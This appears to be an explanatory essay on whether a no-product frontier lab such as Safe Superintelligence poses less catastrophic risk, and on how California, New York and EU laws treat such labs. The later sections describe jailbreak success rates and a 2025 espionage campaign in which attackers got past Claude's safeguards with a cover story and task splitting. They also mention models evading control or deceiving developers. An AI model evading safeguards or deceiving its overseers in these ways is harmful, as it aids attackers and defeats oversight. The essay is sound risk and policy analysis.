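# Does a frontier AI lab that ships no products pose less catastrophic risk?

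## Safe Superintelligence and what it means to ship nothing

A frontier AI lab trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best-known labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to their models, but a lab can also keep its models to itself. Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024, planning to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual work. SSI has released nothing in the more than two years since.

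A lab that ships no products gives customers no chance to misuse its model, but misuse by customers is only one source of catastrophic risk (the chance of mass casualties or comparably large harm). Thieves can still copy the model, and the lab's own staff can use it for tasks where its mistakes matter. Whether such a lab poses less risk than one with customers matters to lawmakers because California and New York reserve the main duties in their frontier AI laws for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

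### Weights, compute and deployment

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software runs the model on examples or problems, measures how far the output falls short, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. After enough repetitions, the weights encode what the model has learned, and the developer stores them as files. Anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's consent and without the filters the developer places around its own service.

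Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Under the California and New York laws, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) counts as a frontier model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for AI hardware of the mid-2020s, would need about 8,000 years to perform that many. Using 8,000 such chips would reduce the time to about one year and cost about $140 million, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The everyday sense of "frontier" is looser and changes as the field advances. In *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of a weekly newsletter, Zvi counted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the new arrivals.

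Deploying a model means making it available for use. External deployment makes it available to people outside the developer, whether paid or free. The developer usually keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests over the internet, though some developers also publish the weights. Internal deployment makes the model available only within the developer's organisation, where researchers may have it write code, run experiments, or work through long tasks as an agent, meaning a model that takes actions on a computer with little supervision. Commercial labs, which sell access to their models, normally do both.

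A no-product lab sells nothing and gives outsiders no access to its models. Both conditions matter because a lab that gave its model away would have no revenue but could have many users, and it would still face whatever risk comes with users.

### SSI from 2024 to 2026

Sutskever co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that did much to start the current wave of deep learning, and co-founded OpenAI. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned to the job. Sutskever left the following May. A month later he announced SSI together with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher.

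SSI's one-page founding statement remains the firmest evidence of its plan. In it, the company calls itself the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders intend to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and they expect the lack of product cycles to insulate the work from short-term commercial pressure. They promised only to skip the intermediate products, not to build a smaller model or approach a dangerous one more slowly. Having no product now is a stage in their plan to ship the most powerful system anyone has built.

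SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, then $2 billion more in April 2025 at $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in the first half of 2025, and Sutskever refused. Gross, the chief executive, then left for Meta's new superintelligence unit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever replaced him, and Levy became president. SSI has about 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

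In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever made the plan sound less settled than it does on the company's website. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight for superintelligence, and Sutskever answered, "Maybe." He saw merit in avoiding day-to-day market competition, but gave two reasons the plan might change: superintelligence might turn out to be a long way off, and there is value in having the best AI out in the world where people can see it. He added that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. He compared the first system released to a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little and still has to learn each job by doing it. Over the previous year, he had also come to attach more importance to deploying AI incrementally and in advance, and he said this might find a place in the company's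 plans again. He had no plan for how SSI would make money, but thought the answer would reveal itself.

This interview came out on 25 November 2025, the day a summary, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), went up on the Effective Altruism Forum. FutureSearch misdates it to July 2026 and reads it as a recent softening. The newest official description of the company therefore appeared eight months after the "maybe", and it still describes a straight-shot lab with one goal and one product. SSI may not have revised its boilerplate, but it has announced no change of plan.

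That newer description closes the 27 July 2026 announcement of SSI's partnership with the chip maker Nvidia. NVIDIA (2026) stated that it had invested in SSI after "rare access" to the lab's closely guarded research, and that its next generation of hardware, the Vera Rubin platform, would let SSI increase its compute "by an order of magnitude" (about tenfold). The companies did not disclose SSI's current compute, the sum invested, the number of chips or a date. By contrast, for its partnership with Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, Nvidia specified at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, a gigawatt being a unit of electrical power used to measure the size of data centres. For SSI there are only outside guesses, such as FutureSearch's median of 0.29 gigawatts in 2028.

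The $5 billion figure that most accounts give for Nvidia's investment comes from the press, not from either company. eWeek used the word "reported" in its headline, *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026), and Bloomberg, according to SiliconANGLE, wrote of "multiple billions". Adding the $5 billion to the $3 billion that Sutskever himself had mentioned to Patel gives about $8 billion, or roughly $160 million per employee. Other totals circulate, the most common being $7 billion. Nobody has published a valuation for the Nvidia round, so people still use the $32 billion valuation from April 2025.

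In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides holds a stake in SSI, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the company planned to release its first model that month. Around 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, posted that he had just got access to a new model, which he did not name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how people linked the two remarks within hours. The commentator Andrew Curran added to the rumour with what he called unverified hearsay about a breakthrough at a lab outside the top tier.

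The Israeli business daily Globes went further in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, citing unnamed experts who believed that SSI's model could update its own weights while reading a document, which ordinary models cannot do. It also reported an estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. Of all these claims, only Baker's had both a named speaker and a named company, and he was wrong about the month. No evidence has emerged that Casado's mystery model was SSI's. If it were, the lab would already have been giving a few outsiders access, and the "no-product" label would need qualifying.

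SSI launched nothing in August. That month, FutureSearch put the chance of SSI publicly showing anything in 2026 at 38%. It later cut that to 8% and put the chance of complete silence through the end of 2028 at 42%. In *AI #197*, at the start of December, Zvi still considered GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. There was no sign of a release from SSI.

### What outsiders cannot tell

The public does not know whether SSI has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or any model near the frontier. In its article on the Nvidia deal, *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, Xataka noted that there is no official information on the project's status, architecture or training method.

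SSI could have afforded a run of 10^26 operations, which on the rough arithmetic above costs about a twentieth of the $3 billion it had raised by late 2025. It is less clear whether Sutskever wanted such a run, since he has argued that testing a new idea does not take the largest computers. He said in the July announcement that SSI now has research "worthy of scaling up", which suggests that its largest run is still to come. FutureSearch expects SSI to reach the frontier only around April 2031, but its forecaster admits to finding the company hard to forecast, and a single guess about such a secretive lab deserves little weight.

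Xataka took Nvidia's investment as a sign that the research is making progress, because nobody invests that much money without reasonable confidence. This argument has some merit, since Nvidia's people got to look inside SSI, which almost nobody else has done. But Globes thought the money would likely return to Nvidia as payment for graphics processors, in which case Nvidia was risking much less than $5 billion. An investor that also supplies the chips can be satisfied with research that merely needs a lot of them. The deal is therefore modest evidence that SSI has promising ideas, but no evidence about whether those ideas are safe.

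SSI illustrates one way to organise a lab, but it is a poor example of a lab with a dangerous model, because nobody outside can show that it has one. It is one of many "neolabs", the investors' term for young companies founded by researchers from the large labs, often with a great deal of money and no product. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, which leaves at least 19 without a commercial product. The count does not show how many of those work near the frontier, and some neolabs do have products. Thinking Machines Lab, the best-known neolab after SSI, raised $2 billion and already has a platform called Tinker, which customers use to adapt AI models to their own purposes.

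### Two labs with the same model

The effect of having a product is easiest to see by comparing two hypothetical labs with equally capable models, one with a product and one without. Any difference in risk must then come from the product and the customers, income, market rivals and outside scrutiny of the model that it brings. Comparing SSI with OpenAI as they are now would not isolate this effect, because OpenAI also has a far larger staff and models of proven capability, and either could account for a difference in risk. If SSI's model is weak, for example, SSI would be safe for that reason even if it had customers.

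A lab's model can lead to catastrophe by several pathways. A customer might use it to build a weapon. A thief might take the weights and do the same. The model might cause the harm from inside the lab, because an employee misuses it or because it acts in ways that nobody intended. Write *p*ᵢ for the probability that pathway *i* leads to a catastrophe over some fixed period. The lab gets through the period safely only if every pathway fails to produce one. If the pathways are independent, the probability of that is the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ), and the lab's total risk is

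*P* = 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ)

Here is the formula at work. Every number in the table is invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Pathway | Commercial lab | No-product lab | No-product lab with weaker internal checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Theft of the weights | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Harm from use inside the lab | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Total risk *P* | 3.95% | 1.99% | 3.97% |

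For the commercial lab, the total risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99), or 3.95%. Removing the customers cuts that by about half, which matches the natural guess but assumes that nothing else changes. The last column drops that assumption. If a lab without customers also lacks the outside testers and user complaints that would have exposed faults in its model, and harm from internal use becomes three times as likely as a result, the advantage disappears. The formula shows only that a zero in one row does not determine the total. Whether anything like this happens in practice is an empirical question that has to be settled for each pathway.

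Independence is a strong assumption because pathways share causes. A lab with careless security, for example, is more exposed to thieves and slower to notice a model misbehaving on its network. Without the assumption, *P* can lie anywhere between the largest single *p*ᵢ, if the catastrophes always coincide, and the sum of the *p*ᵢ, if they never do. That gives 2% to 4% for the commercial lab and 3% to 4% for the lab without customers, in the last column. With complete overlap, the lab without customers is therefore worse, even though the same entries made the two labs look equal under independence.

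Some influences on risk don't fit naturally in a row of their own. Competition with other labs doesn't cause deaths directly, but it can push a lab to cut its testing short, which raises the risk in several rows at once. Secrecy could raise or lower the risk in other rows, since it may prevent both theft and outside criticism. Research automation, the use of AI models to do AI research, is even harder to place. If a lab's model speeds up work on the next model, the two labs may start with equal models but not stay equal for long.

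All of this concerns whether a lab with a given model is safer if it ships no products. People who ask about SSI often want to know instead whether the world is safer because SSI exists. Someone can believe that SSI is safer because it sells nothing and still think the world would be safer if nobody had founded it.

The same formula, applied to labs instead of pathways, shows how adding a safer lab can still raise the total risk (the numbers are again invented). Five commercial labs with a risk of 4% each give the world a total risk of about 18.5%. Adding a no-product lab with a risk of 2% raises the total to about 20.1%. To leave the world no worse off, the new lab would have to reduce the risk at each of the other five from 4% to about 3.6%. It might do that by developing a safety method that the others adopt, or by drawing researchers and chips away from a more reckless lab. It might equally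 raise their risk, if they hurry because they fear what it is building in private. Much depends on where its people and money would have gone otherwise. Nobody can say that with confidence for SSI, although one of its people, Gross, did go to Meta.

A revenue test applies duties only to developers above a stated yearly revenue. A legislature deciding which duties to place on a lab takes the lab's existence as given, so the relevant comparison for a revenue test is the narrower one, between the same model with and without customers.

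## How revenue tests treat a lab with no sales

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses a revenue test to sort developers into two tiers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. A lab enters the lower tier, as a frontier developer, on the day it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. It enters the upper tier, as a large frontier developer, only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

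Money from investors is not revenue, so the billions that SSI has raised do not count. Interest might count, since the Act does not define "gross revenues", but a lab earning 4% a year would need $12.5 billion in savings to reach the $500 million threshold through interest alone.

An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A research lab inside a large company is therefore a large frontier developer even if the lab itself sells nothing. Nvidia's revenue is many times $500 million, but it has announced only an investment in SSI, and an investor without control is not an affiliate. The Act also does not specify how large a stake amounts to control.

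### What SB 53 requires of each tier

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers much more than misuse by customers, and most of it applies to a lab that never releases its model, because the lab still develops, stores and uses it. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the model must have carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did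 it. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

Deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, whether or not anyone pays. Access doesn't count if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a lab can send its model to outside testers without deploying it. Use by the lab's own staff is never deployment, however heavy.

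The table shows what these definitions mean for a no-product lab that has a frontier model and no rich affiliate.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Does it affect the no-product lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Every frontier developer | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes |
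| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation, and tell them they may | Every frontier developer | Yes |
| Publish a short transparency report on deploying a model | Every frontier developer | No, because it deploys nothing |
| Add summaries of its risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | No |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | No |
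| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | No |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for concerns | Large frontier developers | No |

The safety framework, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework, must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. Several are relevant to a lab with no products: how the developer secures unreleased weights, how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", and how it handles the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. But a lab that only uses its models internally doesn't have to produce the framework or the summaries of internal-use risk, because it has no revenue.

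A lab with no sales escapes fairly light obligations. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. They cover "any assessment" that the developer has made, and Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that neither state explicitly requires specific tests. The framework is a stronger constraint, since a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

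The remaining duties are weaker than they look in the table. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a no-product lab that discovers a theft doesn't have to report it until someone is hurt. Loss of control over a model counts only under the same condition. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

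The Act's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A company of about 50 people may have very few such employees, or none if it gives nobody that job. Everyone else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the Act. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue, and other California law may offer the state a remedy.

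### Revenue and exposure

A developer's revenue and the number of outsiders who can reach its model vary separately, so revenue is an unreliable measure of access. This table shows the four kinds of developer that result, all of which have a frontier model.

| | Deploys externally | Uses the model only internally |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue over $500 million** | An established commercial lab. It owes every duty in the Act. | An investment firm that trains a model for its own trading. It owes the framework and internal-use summaries, but no transparency report. |
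| **Revenue of $500 million or less** | A start-up with its first customers, or a lab that gives its weights away. It owes the short transparency report and the duties common to all frontier developers. | A no-product lab. It owes only incident reports, honest statements and whistleblower protection. |

It is hard to use revenue as a measure of exposure when a lab gives its weights away. Suppose a donor-funded lab publishes the weights of a frontier model online. Anyone can then download the model, strip out its safeguards and run it, and the lab can't take it back. Because the lab has no revenue, its transparency report doesn't have to cover the model's dangers. The report must include only the lab's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A company that sells filtered access to the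 same model, and can cut off a customer at any time, has far more obligations once its sales are large enough.

The right-hand column matters more for SSI. The investment firm and the no-product lab could have the same model, use it in the same way and give no outsiders access to it. Only the investment firm would have to send summaries of the risk to California, because its trading business brings in revenue.

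### A lab that starts selling in 2027

The revenue test also lags because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. If a hypothetical lab began heavy internal use of a frontier model in January 2027, opened sales on 1 July and immediately earned $100 million a month, the test would not count that revenue until 2028.

| Date | What happens | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Heavy internal use begins | Frontier developer. It owes no framework and no internal-use summaries. |
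| 1 July 2027 | Sales begin | It publishes the short transparency report, without risk assessments. |
| 1 December 2027 | Revenue for the year passes $500 million | No change |
| 1 January 2028 | A new calendar year begins | Large frontier developer. It now owes a published framework. |
| 31 March 2028 | Three months have passed | On the standard schedule, its first internal-use summary is due. |

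California receives its first summary fifteen months after the heavy internal use began and nine months after the first sale. If the lab had started selling a month later, on 1 August, it would have earned exactly $500 million by the end of the year, and the Act requires more than that. It would then have stayed in the lower tier throughout 2028, despite earning $1.2 billion that year, and moved up on 1 January 2029, a year later than it did.

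For a straight-shot lab, this delay comes at a particularly bad time, because its first release is supposed to be a superintelligence and would follow a year without sales. Unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue, the lab would have to publish the seven items listed above but nothing about its risk assessments. A commercial lab releasing the same system would have to summarise its assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Sutskever expects even a straight shot to end in a gradual release, but that would help only if the early steps brought in enough revenue in one calendar year and the more dangerous steps came after that year ended.

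### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Its original definition of a large developer depended on computing power and could have covered a lab with no sales. An amendment then replaced that definition with California's $500 million revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Enforcement starts in January 2027, and the hypothetical lab above would enter New York's upper tier on the same day as California's.

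Most of the rest of New York's law follows California's, including the framework and the quarterly summaries on internal use. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, but its law has no whistleblower protections of its own. Unlike California, it also requires large developers to file an ownership statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation, though nobody has yet tested whether it could use that power on labs below the revenue line. The law may not reach SSI anyway, because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and SSI's offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

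The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, whether for payment or free. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, pose systemic risk, and it imposes the heaviest duties on their providers. The free open-weight release that faces lighter duties in California would count as placing a model on the market in Europe. A lab that keeps its model to itself appears to have placed nothing on the market.

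Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that the EU AI Act would cover most models in operational use inside a company. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its own use. Recital 97, one of the introductory passages that guide interpretation of the Act, treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Internal use usually involves connecting the model to tools and company infrastructure, which in their view would make it part of such a system. They read the Act's exemption for scientific research narrowly and would not extend it to a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial model development.

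Their argument is weaker for a lab like SSI than for a commercial lab, because the same recital exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A lab with no product looks like the clearest example. A regulator could answer that a straight-shot lab is using its current model to build a future product, but that argument would be new and would rest on a recital, which is not binding in itself. The lab would also have to be using the model in the EU.

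Even if the argument succeeded, regulators would get less information than they would from a sale. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how providers can meet their duties, signatories write a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mostly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes, plus reports of serious incidents.

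Kwon and Casper compared the European rules with SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill, looking for ways internal use could escape oversight. California and New York both want large developers to review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines the phrase. A company might also assess a model in January, then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the model could be considerably more capable, but the company itself decides which changes are big enough to disclose. Regulators also need facts about a lab's training runs and internal systems to know whether the law covers it, but they cannot demand those facts until they know that it does.

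These weaknesses affect developers that already owe the internal-use duties. A lab without revenue doesn't owe them, but the circular problem still applies to it, since California must learn that a lab that discloses nothing has passed 10^26 operations before it can expect an incident report. Kwon and Casper worked from legal texts, so they can show what regulators might miss but not how much harm would result.

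The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act suggests that dropping the revenue test would not be enough. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would cover developers of advanced AI whether or not they have deployed anything, and require them to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But its main sanction for not complying is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. A lab that never planned to release its model could ignore the ban, and officials might not know there was anything to request.

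### Why California chose revenue

The history of SB 53 suggests that legislators chose a revenue test for some reason other than a belief that deployment is the main source of risk, although such a test would be a natural, if crude, way to act on that belief.

As amended on 8 July 2025, the bill had no revenue test. It applied in full to any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it required the developer to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A lab with a frontier model but no products would have had to meet every requirement. Committee amendments for a hearing on 16 July added a revenue test, with the threshold then set at $100 million, the figure Anthropic had recently used in its own transparency proposal. Staff explained in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) that the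 test was meant to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. They also cited the working group of experts whom Newsom had appointed after vetoing an earlier AI bill. The group had advised using training compute, if at all, as a first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look.

By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The same committee's later *SB 53* (2025), written by staff for a hearing on 11 September, lists the increase among changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Other changes on the list also matter for a lab that works in private. Assessments of internal-use risk became confidential summaries, and theft of model weights became reportable only if someone was hurt. The bill also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

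The reason given in the same staff analysis for requiring internal-use summaries is that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment." The committee therefore had this argument before it while the bill limited the requirement to companies with large revenue. The Act's transparency report is based on the assumption that risk arrives with deployment, and the basic version of that report has no revenue test. The revenue threshold reflects a judgement about which companies should bear the paperwork.

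The Legislature's findings fit this reading. In them, the Legislature aims to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also accepts that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed. But a company with little revenue can still be at the frontier, and the exemption covers it too.

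Anthropic came closest to a risk-based defence when it described smaller companies, in its letter of support, as "less likely to develop powerful models". That is plausible as a generalisation, but it does little to justify a revenue test that applies only to companies that have already trained a frontier model or started to. A better argument is that the 10^26 threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, so over time it will cover more and more companies that are well behind the leaders, and revenue is a rough way to exempt them. This is a much better reason to exempt a start-up repeating what others did two years ago than a lab with billions of dollars and a plan to overtake everyone.

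The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups were among those who objected to the size test, and they urged the Legislature to focus on the risk of the model and not the size of the developer. They were quoting Newsom's working group, though the biggest AI companies would have had an obvious interest in seeing smaller rivals share the burden. The working group had warned that thresholds based on the developer could miss important companies, giving the Chinese lab DeepSeek as its example, and could also draw in large companies from other industries that are merely trying out AI.

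### Revenue or spending

Neil Chilson, a technology-policy lawyer, criticized the bill's thresholds most directly in *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written as the bill approached its final vote. He called them "politically understandable but logically inconsistent". He argued that if legislators are worried about what a powerful model can do, the developer's revenue is irrelevant, and a lean start-up's model is no safer than anyone else's. Chilson thought the risks were small and the bill's costs greater than its benefits for companies of any size, so he was not asking California to regulate more labs. His argument is a problem mainly for people who accept the bill's premise, since they need some other reason for exempting low-revenue developers.

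He suggested that, because compliance programmes are expensive, exempting smaller firms may stop the law from protecting established companies and may encourage newcomers to attempt very large training runs. He attributed the exemption to coalition-building by the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener.

This defence is weak for a lab like SSI if the burden is money, and stronger if it is staff time. A lab that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also pay people to write a safety framework. Suppose SSI needed five people for this, at $1 million a year each. The $5 million would be less than 0.2% of the $3 billion it had raised by late 2025, but five people would be about a tenth of its staff. The main burden on a small, rich lab is therefore staff time, which is a reason to keep the paperwork short but a poor reason to require none.

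Chilson also complained that the test counts revenue from any business. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, retailers and hospital systems, had sales above $500 million in 2024, and any of them that trained a frontier model could enter the upper tier at once. He expected nearly all of them to license a model instead, so this may matter little in practice. His worry that large buyers could leave regulated work to exempt firms is more relevant to a lab with no products. A big company that pays a small lab for access to its model gives the lab both revenue and a deployment. If the company instead buys a minority stake and waits, the lab gets the money without earning revenue or deploying a model.

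Nine days before the committee hearing that added the revenue test, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulation should start from the company and not the model. One of their reasons is that training compute is becoming a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, was almost certainly below the usual thresholds, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding. Compute is also hard to count, because it isn't obvious whether to include, for example, failed runs or the computing that produced artificial training data. If a regulated model helps to discover a more efficient design, and the lab then trains a powerful successor below the threshold, someone has to decide whether the successor is regulated too.

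Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a lab's secret training method, or an unvetted employee might sabotage its safety systems. A lab could also quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and contrast both with drug makers, whose pills do not change after they leave the factory. These dangers do not depend on having customers, so they apply equally to a lab with no products.

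California's SB 53 tests a company's revenue, whereas the sample trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted tests its spending. Their trigger would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. In a commercial lab, revenue and research spending tend to grow together. A lab with no products has no revenue however much research it does, but its spending still reflects the scale of that research. Counting planned spending also removes most of the delay, because a lab would be covered in the year of a big training run rather than after a year of big sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could combine a spending test with the 10^26 line, as SB 53 does with a revenue test.

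A billion dollars is a high threshold, though. A lab could train a frontier model for a fraction of that, and SSI may not have been spending a billion a year before the Nvidia deal. Ball and Ramakrishnan present the figure as an example, which lawmakers could change. They expect some companies to split their spending among subsidiaries, but say courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, for instance with the common-control tests of banking law. California's affiliate rule serves a similar purpose. They worry more that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers far behind the frontier, whom no sensible spending threshold would cover, and they admit they have no very good answer.

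Kwon and Casper suggest a trigger that doesn't depend on money. Duties could begin once an AI system does important work that its developer relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. This trigger would fit a no-product lab best, but regulators would have to rely on the lab's own account of what its systems do.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of "large frontier developer" to cover "well-resourced frontier developers". SSI is already well-resourced in the ordinary sense of the words. The department has to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply to it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A lab could tell early whether it met a spending test, since it knows its budget before it starts training,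 but someone would have to define AI research spending and find a way to check it at a private company. The department can only advise, and any change would need a new law.

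## Risks that come through customers

The best argument for going easier on a no-product lab is that strangers can't use its model to attack other people.

### What external deployment adds

A lab with no products and 50 employees can interview everyone who uses its model, while a commercial lab with 100 million users knows most of them only by an email address. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one person in ten million wants to kill on a large scale and could do it with expert help. The commercial lab would then have about ten such people among its users. The small lab would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of employing one, even if it hired at random.

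Commercial labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block conversations that look harmful. Some users try to get round these safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's own set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a public service gives attackers many chances to try, and even at 91.5%, someone who could make 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts aren't independent and an attacker who gets past the refusals still has to evade the classifiers and avoid a ban.

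Customers also connect models to their own email, code and databases and let them work as agents. A model can do damage there even if the customer is honest. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists two dangers that came with general release. A misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments. Neither danger was in scope when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model offered only to selected partners. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low. A lab with no customers doesn't put its model to work inside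 other AI developers or governments.

A commercial lab can cut off access to a model when something goes wrong. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch and later restored it. But the lab has to notice misuse before it can respond, and a suspension can't retrieve code or instructions that a customer has already saved.

A lab that publishes its weights cannot withdraw the model afterward. It has no list of who has copied the files, and existing copies keep working after the lab takes down the download page. Those copies come without the lab's classifiers, account bans and usage logs. The refusals the lab trained into the model are included, but a user with the weights can train them out. The danger can also grow after release, since other people may give the model better tools or further training years later.

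### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

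The attackers got past the model's training by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software then split each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example from the campaign, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

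Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. It could do this because the attackers used the model through a service it could monitor. If they had used downloaded weights, Anthropic would have had no requests to examine and no accounts to ban.

The campaign is good evidence that capable attackers will use a commercial product, and that safeguards can fail against a simple cover story. It is much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because Anthropic reported stolen data but no deaths and no damage on the scale required by SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The model's output also contained exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. All of these details come from Anthropic, which can see only how people use its own models.

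But it wasn't an isolated case. The malware catalogue Malpedia has an entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report that lists 37 of the company's codes for groups it tracks, though that number doesn't show how much harm any of the groups did.

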